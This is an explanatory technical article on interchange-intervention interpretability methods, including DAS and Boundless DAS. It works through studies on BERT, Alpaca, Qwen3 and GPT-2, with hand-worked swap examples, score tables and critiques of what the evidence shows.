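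A short program gives the correct label for every example. Let L be true if the premise's noun entails the hypothesis's noun, as "poodle" entails "dog", and let N be true if the sentences contain "not". Then the premise entails the hypothesis exactly when

L ≠ N

With "plants" and "flowers" under negation, L is false and N is true, so the answer is "entails". Geiger, Wu and colleagues compared three algorithms that all give this answer:

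- Relation-and-negation computes L and N, and then compares them.
- Relation-only computes L, and takes account of "not" in the last step.
- Stored-word keeps one of the two nouns, and leaves everything else to the last step.

The paper's main text describes the stored noun as coming from the premise, but its appendix describes swapping the hypothesis's noun. The examples below follow the appendix.

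### The swaps by hand

| | Premise | Hypothesis | L | N | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The child is not holding an animal | The child is not holding a cat | false | true | entails |
| Source | The woman is washing a poodle | The woman is washing a dog | true | false | entails |

Under relation-and-negation, swapping L makes both variables true, so the output changes to "neutral". Swapping N makes both false, which also gives "neutral". Swapping both gives the source's answer, "entails". Relation-only has no N to swap, and its prediction for swapping L is the same as before.

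Under stored-word, the swap brings in the noun "dog", so the network should compare "animal" with "dog" under the base's negation. An animal need not be a dog, so the relation is false, N is true, and the output stays "entails". This base and source are therefore a separating pair for relation-only and stored-word.

Such pairs are harder to find here than in hierarchical equality, because the two algorithms disagree only if the borrowed noun is more general than the source's premise noun and more specific than the base's, or the reverse. "Dog" qualifies because it is more general than "poodle" and more specific than "animal". If the source's premise had been "dog" and its hypothesis "poodle", L would have been false in the source, and "animal" doesn't entail "poodle" either, so both algorithms would have given "entails".

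A noun like "instrument" will rarely qualify, because it is nearly always the general member of its pair. MoNLI contains many such nouns. Its 1,202 negated examples fall under 33 nouns in the researchers' list, and three of them ("person", "instrument" and "food") account for 392. The list also has some intermediate nouns, such as "dog", so separating pairs exist, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues don't report how common such pairs were among the swaps.

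The experimenters also had to avoid swaps that left the correct label unclear. If the borrowed noun were "car" and the base's premise contained "tree", neither would entail the other. So they chose only nouns that are more general or more specific than the base's premise noun.

### Swapping whole vectors

BERT splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token at each of its 12 layers. It does the same for a marker at the start of the input, and computes its verdict from the marker's vector in the last layer. In the 2020 study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts looked for L in the vectors of the marker and the two nouns at every layer, 36 vectors in total.

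Probes could read L from 34 of the 36 places, so they did little to narrow the search. The researchers ran a random sample of swaps at every place, then chose the hypothesis noun's vector in the third layer and ran a swap there for every pair of examples, about 7 million in all. They then looked for sets of examples within which every swap gave the output that the program predicts. The largest had 98 examples, under 4% of the dataset, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37.

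The researchers calculated that if each swap succeeded or failed by a coin flip, the expected number of sets larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this comparison is lenient, because swaps between similar sentences tend to succeed or fail together. The researchers also required some swaps in each set to change the output, to exclude vectors that don't affect it, and they report many pairs for which the swap did.

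They concluded that BERT "at least partially" contains the program. They also listed reasons why the sets might understate how fully BERT contains it. One is that whole vectors may be too coarse a unit. For example, a vector that carries both L and N would fail a test of L alone, because the swap would also bring in the source's negation.

### What the learned rotations found

DAS avoids that problem because it can swap some directions of a vector and leave the others unchanged. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to a BERT model that had perfect accuracy on MoNLI. A rotation covering all the tokens together would have had about 15 billion parameters, so they searched only the marker's vector. The table gives the IIA.

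| Dimensions per variable | Relation-and-negation, layer 7 | Relation-and-negation, layer 9 | Relation-and-negation, layer 11 | Relation-only, layer 9 | Stored-word, layer 9 | Stored word inside the relation's subspace, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

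In layer 9, relation-and-negation reaches 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable, while the closest neuron-aligned match scored about 0.5. The paper's brute-force baseline scores for BERT are identical to those in the hierarchical equality table. This looks like a copying error, so the baseline can't serve as a comparison.

In layer 7, relation-only scored between 0.88 and 0.91, well above the 0.65 to 0.67 for relation-and-negation. In the equality network, a perfect score for the coarser algorithm guaranteed one for the finer algorithm, because the swap site and its remainder made up the whole layer. That guarantee doesn't hold here, because the swaps affect only the marker's vector and later layers can still get "not" from other tokens. One explanation for the gap is that by layer 7 the marker's vector carries much of the information about the nouns but little about negation, though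 a poor result from the search would produce the same gap.

### One relation or two words?

Stored-word also scored well in layer 9, with an IIA of 0.93 to 0.96, whereas the corresponding rival in the equality network, first-object, had stayed near 0.5. The splitting test, which searched for one noun inside the subspace for L, scored 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" holding two words that BERT had not yet compared.

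This reasoning is sound because a site that holds both nouns would pass every swap of L, like a site that stores two digits instead of their sum. So the score of 1.00 can't show whether BERT has already compared the nouns. Someone who relied on that score alone would probably have reported that BERT computes entailment by layer 9.

The evidence that BERT stores two words is weaker than the scores make it look, mainly because few swaps separate the two algorithms. If a network's site held only L, a rotation that finds L would pass every stored-word swap on which the algorithms agree. If only 3% of the swaps separated them, this network would score 0.97 without storing any nouns. In the equality task, half of the swaps separated the corresponding algorithms, so a similar score there would have been strong evidence for stored objects.

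As with the equality networks, the scores come from the swaps used to train the rotations, although the researchers also tracked accuracy on unseen swaps. Overfitting is a bigger worry here because a 768-dimensional rotation has 294,528 parameters, and the researchers trained it on 24,000 swaps for relation-and-negation and 10,000 for each rival. The equality rotations had far fewer parameters and many more swaps. The researchers ran the random-weights control only on equality networks, although BERT's layers are much wider.

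Another reason to discount small differences in the table is that the search may not find the best subspace. One 128-dimensional half of the 256-dimensional relation subspace scored 0.98 for the stored noun. The search over all 128-dimensional subspaces of the vector could have chosen that half, but its best result was 0.93. If the two searches used comparable swaps, the wider one fell at least five points short of the best available score.

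Even if the site does hold something about each noun separately, that could be how general the noun is rather than which noun it is. Every pair in MoNLI consists of a more general and a more specific noun, so the program only has to determine which is which. It could do this by comparing numbers, say 1 for "poodle", 2 for "dog" and 3 for "animal". A consistent numbering exists for the whole vocabulary because no chain of increasingly general nouns leads back to the noun it started from. Swaps limited to related nouns can't rule out a network that stores two such numbers, since it would pass all the relation swaps and all the stored-word swaps without distinguishing "dog" from other nouns with the same number.

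A sharper test would use only intermediate nouns like "dog" and score the rotation on nouns it wasn't trained on. If IIA stayed near 0.97, the site could not hold only L. To tell whether the site stores the words or their generality, the test would also need a task in which the noun's identity affects the answer in some other way.

### A tree of relations

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested a much larger algorithm on BERT two years before DAS. They used sentences from Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a template-generated dataset with quantifiers such as "every" and "not every", optional adjectives and adverbs, and negation. In a typical pair, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

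The algorithm was *natural logic*, which derives the relation between two sentences from the relations between their parts. It matches each word of the premise with a word of the hypothesis, finds the relation between each pair, and combines these into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences. For example, "happy baker" entails "baker", so the statements "some happy baker" and "no baker" contradict each other. If a swap replaces this relation with its reverse, the one between "baker" and "happy baker", the algorithm gives the same output as it would for "some baker" and "no happy baker". These are neutral, because the baker may be unhappy.

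The researchers trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. Both got over 99% of the training examples right. The test set was designed to be as hard as possible while still giving a learner enough information to solve it. On this set, BERT got 88.5%, the LSTM got 46.3%, and BERT without its general language training got about 49%.

They tested 14 nodes of the tree, one at a time, and their main results cover 13 of them. Each hypothesized algorithm computes the relation at one node as its only intermediate variable, then computes everything else in its last step. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran swaps between all ordered pairs at dozens of locations in the network. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions and at least one was impactful. The table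 gives the size of that set for some of the nodes, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

| Relation between | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| Negations | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Object adjectives | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Subject quantifiers | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Verb phrases | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Subject noun phrases | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Subject nouns | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The LSTM's best result at any of the 13 nodes was 2.5%. BERT's results were between 5.5% and 21.4%, except at the object noun phrases. This gap fits the difference in test accuracy. But the sets of examples for different nodes need not overlap, so the study didn't identify any examples on which BERT follows the whole tree. The researchers claimed only that BERT "partially realizes" the tree.

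The researchers also helped both networks learn the tree by training them to predict the relation between every pair of matched phrases, as well as between whole sentences. Without this phrase-level training, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The swaps therefore show that BERT used some of the relations it had been trained to predict, which is less surprising than if it had learned them from sentence labels alone.

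To check the result for object noun phrases, the researchers tried 22 variations, in which the variable depended on one or two fewer words or on one extra word. All gave smaller sets, but adding the premise's subject noun gave 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer than the original 383. Ten of the 22 gave more than 30%. Such similar algorithms probably agree on most swaps, so set size doesn't distinguish them well. The measure also requires only one impactful pair, so a set of 383 examples could contain many swaps that would succeed even at a site with no effect.

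The best site for the object noun phrases was the vector above the premise's object adjective in the fourth layer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues inferred that BERT had combined four words there into a relation, but the MoNLI result casts doubt on this. Geiger, Lu and colleagues swapped the whole vector, so the swaps would also have succeeded if the vector had held the two noun phrases uncombined. Their variations tested which words the variable depends on, but not whether BERT had already compared the phrases.

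### Later tests of relations between categories

Both studies are several years old and concern a small model trained on narrow datasets, so they are more useful as lessons about the method than as descriptions of current language models. More recent benchmarks incorporate some of those lessons. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a separate set of base and source prompts for each variable in an algorithm, so researchers can choose pairs for what they reveal about that variable instead of relying on a random sample.

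*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) studies the relation behind MoNLI, that one category includes another, by testing where language models represent a subject's type or broader class. After a swap between subjects of different types, the model should report the source's type but give the same answers as before about the base's other attributes. A site that stored the identity of the whole word would probably bring over the source's other attributes too, and so fail the test. MoNLI could not provide this check because its only output was a single label.

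## Price ranges in Alpaca: four candidate algorithms

The equality networks and the BERT models learned their tasks from examples made for those tasks. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tried activation swaps on Alpaca, a general-purpose model that already had the skill they wanted to study. Stanford researchers had made Alpaca by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA to follow instructions.

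Each prompt gives Alpaca an amount and tells it to say yes if the amount is between two prices and no otherwise. If the prices are 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, the right answer is Yes for 3.50 dollars and No for 9.50. Wu and colleagues drew the prices at random between 0.00 and 9.99 but kept the two bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on other gaps. With this restriction, it was right about 85% of the time. They had also tried math, logic, question-answering and coding tasks on several open models of the time, but mostly struggled to find any that the models did well.

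### Four algorithms and the swaps that separate them

Call the lower bound X, the upper bound Y and the amount Z. The four candidate algorithms all give the right answer to every prompt:

- Lower-bound computes P = (Z ≥ X), and then the output "P and Z ≤ Y" in one step.
- Both-bounds computes P = (Z ≥ X) and Q = (Z ≤ Y), and then the output "P and Q".
- Midpoint computes M = (X + Y)/2, and outputs Yes if the distance |Z − M| is at most half the width of the range, (Y − X)/2.
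- Stored-bracket keeps the pair (X, Y), and leaves the whole comparison to the last step.

The definition of the midpoint algorithm is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues describe the distance |Z − M| as a separate step, then write that they align "only with the mid-point variable". This most naturally means that they swap M, but swapping the distance would give different outputs, so the table has a row for each.

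| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 to 4, amount 5 | 2 to 4, amount 1 | 2.50 to 7.50, amount 1.50 |
| Source | 6 to 8, amount 7 | 6 to 8, amount 7 | 3.50 to 8.50, amount 9.50 |
| No swap | No | No | No |
| Swap the lower-bound test P | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swap the upper-bound test Q | Yes | No | No |
| Swap the midpoint M | No | No | No |
| Swap the distance from the midpoint | Yes | Yes | No |
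| Swap the bracket | No | No | No |

The first two pairs use narrower ranges than the real prompts to keep the arithmetic easy. In pair 1, the base amount of 5 is too high for its range. The source amount passes its own upper-bound test, so swapping Q turns the base's failed test into a pass, and the output becomes Yes. If we swap the bracket, the network should compare 5 with the range 6 to 8, so the output stays No.

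In pair 2, the base amount of 1 is too low. Swapping Q leaves the output at No, because the lower-bound test still fails. Swapping the distance changes the output to Yes, because the source amount lies exactly in the middle of its range and its distance of 0 is within the base's half-width of 1. But swapping M gives a distance of |1 − 7| = 6, so the output is No. Swapping M in pair 2 therefore doesn't separate the midpoint algorithm from the upper-bound test. Swapping M in pair 1 does, because |5 − 7| = 2 is also more than 1, so the output is No.

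Pair 3 comes from the paper's appendix. The base amount is too low and the source amount is too high, so the answer to both prompts is No. Only swapping the lower-bound test gives Yes.

None of the three pairs separates M from the bracket, because that requires ranges of different widths. One pair that does separate them has a base with range 1.00 to 7.00 and amount 5.00, and a source with range 6.00 to 8.50. Swapping M changes it to 7.25. The amount is 2.25 away from that, which is less than the base's half-width of 3.00, so the output is Yes. Swapping the bracket gives No, because 5.00 is below the source's lower bound of 6.00.

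The lower-bound and both-bounds algorithms are nested, like left-relation and both-relations in the equality task, so the main comparison is between these two boundary tests and the other two algorithms.

### Learning how large the site should be

In DAS, the experimenter decides in advance how many dimensions k each variable occupies. Alpaca represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so trying every k would take 4,096 training runs for each site. Wu and colleagues needed an hour and a half per run on one A100 graphics processor, and at that rate the runs for one site would take about 256 days. Their method, *Boundless DAS*, learns k and the rotation in a single run.

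It does this by blending the two inputs during training instead of switching each coordinate completely. Suppose a variable occupies the rotated coordinates between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Coordinate k then takes a share m of its value from the source and the rest from the base:

m = σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β)

new value = (1 − m) × base value + m × source value

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a "temperature" that sets how gradual the boundary is. If the boundaries are 0 and 300 and β is 50, coordinate 290 takes about 55% of its value from the source and coordinate 310 takes about 45%. Moving a boundary slightly changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the boundary. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1. By the end, with the same boundaries, coordinate 290 comes entirely from the source and coordinate 310 entirely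 from the base. For the final test, the researchers round every share to 0 or 1, which makes the intervention an ordinary swap. Restricting each variable to one unbroken block of coordinates doesn't limit which directions it can use, because the rotation can place any direction of the original vector at any coordinate.

The rotation has 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 swaps and tested it on 1,000 others, a stricter test than in earlier DAS work, which scored rotations on their training swaps. They repeated this at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, for the tokens from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. Each variable took up 5–10% of the vector in successful runs, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, while in failed runs the block of dimensions assigned to a variable shrank to zero.

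The researchers estimate that the method would also work on Bloom, a model with 176 billion parameters, where the rotation would have 205 million entries. But the method handles only one token at a time. Treating ten of Alpaca's tokens as a single site would need a rotation with 1.6 billion entries, too many for the hardware they used.

### The scores, by algorithm and by site

| Algorithm | Approximate IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA at any site |
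|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both-bounds | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Stored-bracket | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two boundary algorithms score at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. Even a correct account of the network couldn't be expected to score much more than this, because Alpaca gets 15% of the prompts wrong. Scores can exceed accuracy, partly because the prompts in the swaps have a different mix of answers. The scores are also slightly inflated, since each is the best across three training runs and all the sites. With 1,000 test swaps the standard error is about one point, so picking the best score could add a few points, but it couldn't explain a gap of 14 to 20 points.

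Stored-bracket covers (0.72 − 0.60) ÷ (0.85 − 0.60) = 48% of the distance from its random-rotation floor to Alpaca's accuracy, and midpoint covers 40%. Both score above their floors, so the swaps don't show that these variables are completely absent. An intermediate score can also come from an algorithm that fits some inputs almost perfectly and others badly, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found for a score of 0.78.

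The boundary algorithms score high around layer 10 at token 75, shortly after the amount. Their scores drop at tokens 76 to 79 and rise again in later layers at the last token, from which Alpaca produces its answer. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca has finished the boundary tests by token 75 and later copies the results to the end of the prompt. The midpoint and stored-bracket algorithms score somewhat above the floor at every position, and no similar pattern stands out.

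In the programming tutorial *Boundless DAS*, Wu (2023) reran the lower-bound test at layer 15 and token 80, the second-to-last token. The test reached 0.96 on a sample of prompts where Alpaca's accuracy was 0.92.

A site that doesn't affect the answer could still score well above 0.50 on lower-bound swaps, depending on how the experimenter draws the pairs. The code in a follow-up notebook, *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023), includes a recipe for drawing them. In half of the pairs the algorithm's output after the swap is Yes. The base amount is then equally likely to be below or inside its range, and only the bases inside have the answer Yes already. In the other half the output is No, and four of the five equally likely combinations have a base whose answer is already No. A site with no effect on a network that never made mistakes would therefore score

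½ × ²⁄₄ + ½ × ⁴⁄₅ = 0.65

A site that held only the final answer would also score 0.65 on these pairs. Scores of 0.90 and above are clearly better than either.

### Controls, and transfer to new prompts

A rotation with 16.8 million entries might be flexible enough to produce the algorithm's answers from irrelevant activations. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At layer 10 and token 75, the IIA for both-bounds fell from 0.83 to 0.53. This drop shows that the choice of directions matters, but it doesn't rule out that the learned rotation produces the answers from irrelevant activations.

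A harder control used a LLaMA with random weights, which can't do the task. Boundless DAS on its first layer reached an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The method could push the network toward "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and toward "dog" and "give" in the same way. The alignment's IIA dropped to zero on new kinds of prompts and on another random network.

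This makes transfer useful evidence, because if a site carries the result of a test like "the amount is above the lower bound", the rotation that isolates it should keep working when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Wu and colleagues kept the learned alignments fixed and tried three changes.

| Prompts used for the test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the main map of scores |
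|---|---|---|---|
| Range from training (5.49 to 8.49) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New range (2.51 to 5.51) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the start | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" as the answers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The test with a new range used the lower-bound algorithm, and the other two tests used both-bounds. During training on a single range, "above the lower bound" and "above 5.49" were equivalent. In the new range they differ for an amount such as 4.00, which is above the lower bound but below 5.49. An alignment that depended on the particular number should have done worse there, but IIA didn't drop. This is good evidence for a variable that represents a relation between the amount and the bound, though the test covered only two ranges of equal width.

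GPT-4 generated the added sentences, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams." Adding them moved the rest of the prompt to later positions, so the alignment doesn't depend on one fixed place in the text.

When Wu and colleagues changed the answers to "True" and "False", scores fell mainly in the top three layers they tested at the last token. Leaving these sites out raises the correlation with the main map from 0.87 to 0.92. The scores probably fell because activations at these sites already encode the word Alpaca is about to write, so a swap carries over "Yes" or "No" along with the result of the test. The earlier sites are therefore better evidence for boundary tests.

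The researchers also looked at prompts that Alpaca answers incorrectly. The best IIA on these prompts was 0.71, although accuracy was zero by design. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism here and narrowly misses the right answer. This number is hard to interpret because there are only two possible answers. If Alpaca answers the base incorrectly, swapping a site that has no effect leaves the wrong answer in place, which matches the algorithm's output on every swap that should change the answer.

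All these transfer tests concern the boundary algorithms. They show that the alignment isn't an accident of the training prompts, but they don't show whether another algorithm would fit the same swaps equally well.

### What the scores leave open

The result supports the claim that around layer 10, part of Alpaca's vector at token 75 behaves like the outcome of the two boundary tests, but it doesn't show that this outcome is stored as a true-or-false value. The site could instead hold the margin Z − X, much as the hand-built equality network stores the difference w − x, and still pass every swap of P as long as the later layers use only the margin's sign.

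Alpaca may still store the bracket, despite the low scores for stored-bracket. The vector at each token depends only on the text up to that token, and the bounds come before the amount, so Alpaca has to keep some record of them until it reaches the amount. If we replaced the vectors at all the tokens before the amount, in every layer, with those from the source, Alpaca would give exactly the answer it gives to a prompt with the source's bounds and the base's amount. Stored-bracket would then score as high as Alpaca's ordinary accuracy on such prompts, so it is a correct but uninformative description of this earlier stage. The search covered only single tokens from the amount onward, where the boundary tests fit better.

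The same reasoning applies to the midpoint algorithm. The midpoint and half-width together determine both bounds, and the bounds determine them, so swapping the whole record can't show which form Alpaca uses. To find out, an experimenter would have to swap the midpoint alone at the earlier tokens.

The algorithm has only one variable for the lower-bound test, but several sites in Alpaca carry it. Wu, Du and Pimentel swapped in values at tokens 75 and 80 of layer 15 from two different sources. The swaps worked well when the sources agreed on the test, but when they disagreed, Alpaca's answer tended to follow token 75. They called this a possible voting mechanism and said that it needed more tests. The single-variable algorithm doesn't specify what should happen in such a conflict, so it is an incomplete account of how Alpaca stores and combines the results. The same notebook includes a rerun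 of stored-bracket with a score of 0.68, but the code trains the rotation at token 81 and tests it at token 75, so the score adds little evidence.

The comparison also can't rank algorithms that nobody proposed. Stanford's project page, *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), says the method can rank proposed alignments but can't settle anything about those that fail. For example, Boundless DAS might have missed a midpoint variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes DAS more generally as a test under a specified family of interventions, so the conclusion depends on which swaps the experimenter chooses. Here, all the swaps use prompts from one template and its close variants, so the scores are no evidence about how Alpaca handles a price range in an ordinary conversation, or a range of dates.

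### A similar choice in newer models

Alpaca dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, which may solve the price task differently. A related paper, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on deciding which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. It used several Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

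The obvious algorithm converts both quantities to the same unit and compares them. An alternative multiplies the ratio of the two numbers by the ratio of the two units. If the result is above 1, the left quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the ratios are about 91.7 and 1/100, and their product is about 0.917, so 1.2 m is larger. The analysis uses logarithms, which turn the ratios into differences and the product into a sum.

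Both algorithms always give the correct answer, but swaps can distinguish them. Each swap takes the algorithm's two variables from different sources, such as "500 cm or 1 m" and "1 mm or 1 m". Under the ratio algorithm, the swap combines the number ratio of 500 from the first source with the unit ratio of 1/1,000 from the second. The product is 0.5, so the right quantity should come out larger. Under the shared-scale algorithm, the swap combines the left quantity of 5 m from the first source with the right quantity of 1 m from the second, so the left quantity should come out larger.

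Sasaki and colleagues trained DAS on 20,000 such swaps and tested it on 1,000 others. Half of the swaps change the answer, so chance is 0.5. At the last token of the second unit, the ratio algorithm had the highest IIA in every layer they reported for Qwen3-4B, and the other models showed the same pattern. Shared-scale also scored above chance, but consistently lower than the ratio algorithm.

They tested two more sets of variables, one with both numbers and both units kept separate, and one with the number ratio and two separate units. These also scored lower than the ratio algorithm, but that is weaker evidence because both are finer versions of it. Swapping both numbers together, for example, also swaps their ratio. As with the nested algorithms in the equality task, an ideal search would never score the coarser one lower.

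The language models made most of their mistakes when the two quantities were nearly equal, which neither algorithm would do if it ran exactly. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear models to Qwen3-4B's preferences on such close comparisons of metric lengths. The exact margin between the quantities explained only 2% of the variation, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The researchers conclude that the language models combine rough heuristics instead of converting units exactly. The swaps support only part of that conclusion, because they were scored against the exact rule. Their high IIA is evidence that the language models use number and unit differences, but the evidence that they combine them crudely comes from the errors and the linear models.

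## Tasks where an algorithm fits only some inputs

On the price task, the midpoint and stored-bracket algorithms reached an IIA of about 0.7, which isn't enough to accept or reject either one. An average like this doesn't show which inputs the failures come from. Suppose an algorithm P gets an IIA of 81% on each of two networks, in a task with so many possible answers that swaps rarely succeed by chance. Network A runs P on every input, but its site is noisy, so every swap has a 19% chance of failing. Network B runs P on 90% of inputs and another algorithm on the other 10%, and a swap fails if either input is in the 10%.

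| Base and source | Share of all pairs | Successful swaps, network A | Successful swaps, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the 90% | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| One in each group | 18% | 81% | 0% |
| Both in the 10% | 1% | 81% | 0% |
| All pairs | 100% | 81% | 81% |

P approximately describes what network A does on all inputs and exactly describes what network B does on most inputs. To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter can run swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs and look for the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeds. In a sample of 100 inputs, the largest set for network B contains about 90. If network A's swap failures are independent, the chance that its largest set contains 15 or more is under 2%.

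Geiger and colleagues searched for sets of inputs on which an algorithm fits BERT. If even one swap between two inputs failed, the two could not be in the same set.

### Assigning an algorithm to each input

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) considered that criterion too rigid and proposed an alternative that tolerates some failures and allows more than one algorithm. They trained the language model GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. In each layer, they used DAS to look for seven quantities: the numbers X, Y and Z, their three pairwise sums, and the total.

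Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the separate numbers. By layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, Z and X + Y had the highest IIA of the six quantities other than the total, but all six were only partly accurate. The total scored 100% in every layer, but it determines the answer by itself, so the researchers call an algorithm based on it trivial. They inferred that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The average IIA scores alone don't establish this, because a noisy site could produce them too.

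Their *combined model* divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own algorithm. For example, it could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, and add Y and Z first when X is larger. A search finds the groups:

1. For each candidate algorithm, run swaps between all pairs of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. For each candidate, build a group, beginning with the inputs that have the most successful swaps. Add inputs as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold.
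3. Assign the largest of these groups to its algorithm, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Leave any remaining inputs to the trivial algorithm.

The threshold sets how faithful the hypothesis must be. The hypothesis's *strength* is the share of inputs with a non-trivial algorithm. In layer 7, combinations such as Z with Y + Z covered more inputs on the sums than either part alone at thresholds of 90% and above, but had no advantage at 80%.

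The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". There are 64 inputs, because X and Y can each be true or false, each of three places may or may not have a "not", and the connective is "and" or "or". One algorithm evaluates the inside of the brackets before applying the outer "not", so it computes X′, the value of X after its own "not". Another first moves the outer "not" inside the brackets, so it computes V, the value of X after both its own "not" and the outer one. In layer 10, at a threshold of 100%, single candidates covered at most 50% of the inputs. Combining X with X′ raised coverage to 75%, and combining V with the "not" in front of X raised it to 88%.

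Sites with no effect on the output could score as high as the first two of these numbers. Swapping the candidate X should never change the answer on the 32 inputs where X is true, so a site with no effect passes every swap on them, and that gives 50%. X′ is true in 16 of the other 32 inputs, and a site with no effect passes on those for the candidate X′ in the same way, which brings the total to 75%. The 88% is better evidence because it amounts to 56 inputs, and sites with no effect could account for at most 48 with that combination.

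At a threshold of 80%, every candidate covered all 64 inputs by itself. But only a quarter of the swaps of a variable like X should change the answer, so a site with no effect would score about 75%. The sums are a stricter test, because a site with no effect could cover only 100 of the 1,000 inputs for each candidate.

The search also leaves out swaps between groups. If two equal groups together cover 75% of the inputs, only 28% of all input pairs fall within a single group, so a combined model can score 100% on faithfulness even though most swaps aren't counted.

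### A recipe for finding out where a hypothesis fails

Li and colleagues use a similar search to find out why a hypothesis fails on some inputs and how to improve it. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that the model's ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a site for the hypothesized variable, using DAS or swaps of whole vectors. The remaining steps are for sites with an intermediate IIA.
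3. Run swaps between all pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions. Then search for large groups, or *buckets*, in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link. The inputs left over are the badly explained ones.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of an input it hasn't seen, either from labels written by hand or from the model's activations.

They tried the recipe on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to judge whether six tokens satisfy a formula. Let o₁ be true if the third and fifth tokens differ, o₂ if the first and last differ, and o₃ if the second and fourth match. The correct answer is

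(o₁ and o₂) or o₃

The formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ is equivalent to (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃). The network was trained only on the correct answers, so it could have learned either formula. It reached 99.7% accuracy.

The researchers began with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a site in layer 7 where this hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78. The condition "o₁ and o₂", written o₄, was always false in the well-explained bucket and always true in the other.

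We should expect this if the site carries o₃. After a swap, the network's answer is "o₄ from the base, or o₃ from the source", while the hypothesis takes both from the source. The two answers differ only when the source's o₃ is false (half the time) and o₄ differs between base and source (3/8 of the time). The IIA should therefore be 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A network that runs one formula on every input would produce this intermediate score without noise or a second algorithm, because the hypothesis left out a variable.

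The researchers then made o₄ a variable. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect site for it in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. They repeated the procedure at the weaker site and found a bucket in which o₁ was always false, which suggested that the network builds o₄ from o₁ and o₂. They concluded that the network computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, rather than the equivalent formula.

The nearly perfect site for o₄ supports this, because the other formula never computes o₄. A site that held both o₁ and o₂ would pass the same swaps under either formula, but this site has only one dimension, which leaves little room for two separate values. The bucket in which o₁ is false is weaker evidence, because o₄ is also false there, so swapping it should never change the answer. A direct search with DAS, which found o₁ at the same site in layer 5, is more informative.

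Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, but they had written the formula themselves and could describe each bucket using o₁, o₂ and o₃. For a task without a known formula, someone has to work out what the inputs in a bucket have in common. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method works within a specified task and candidate hypothesis, and that they mostly tested single-variable hypotheses.

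### Results on language models

The researchers also applied the recipe to two pretrained language models. The table's last column gives the score a site with no effect would get inside the well-explained bucket, assuming the inputs there are evenly distributed.

| Model and hypothesized variable | Result over all inputs | Well-explained buckets | IIA inside | Site with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
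| GPT-2 small, final answer | IIA 0.78 | o₄ false | High | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B, position in a list | 24% of pairs linked | Positions 1–3 and 10 | 98% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language of a city | IIA 0.14 | English; Spanish | About 98% | 100% |

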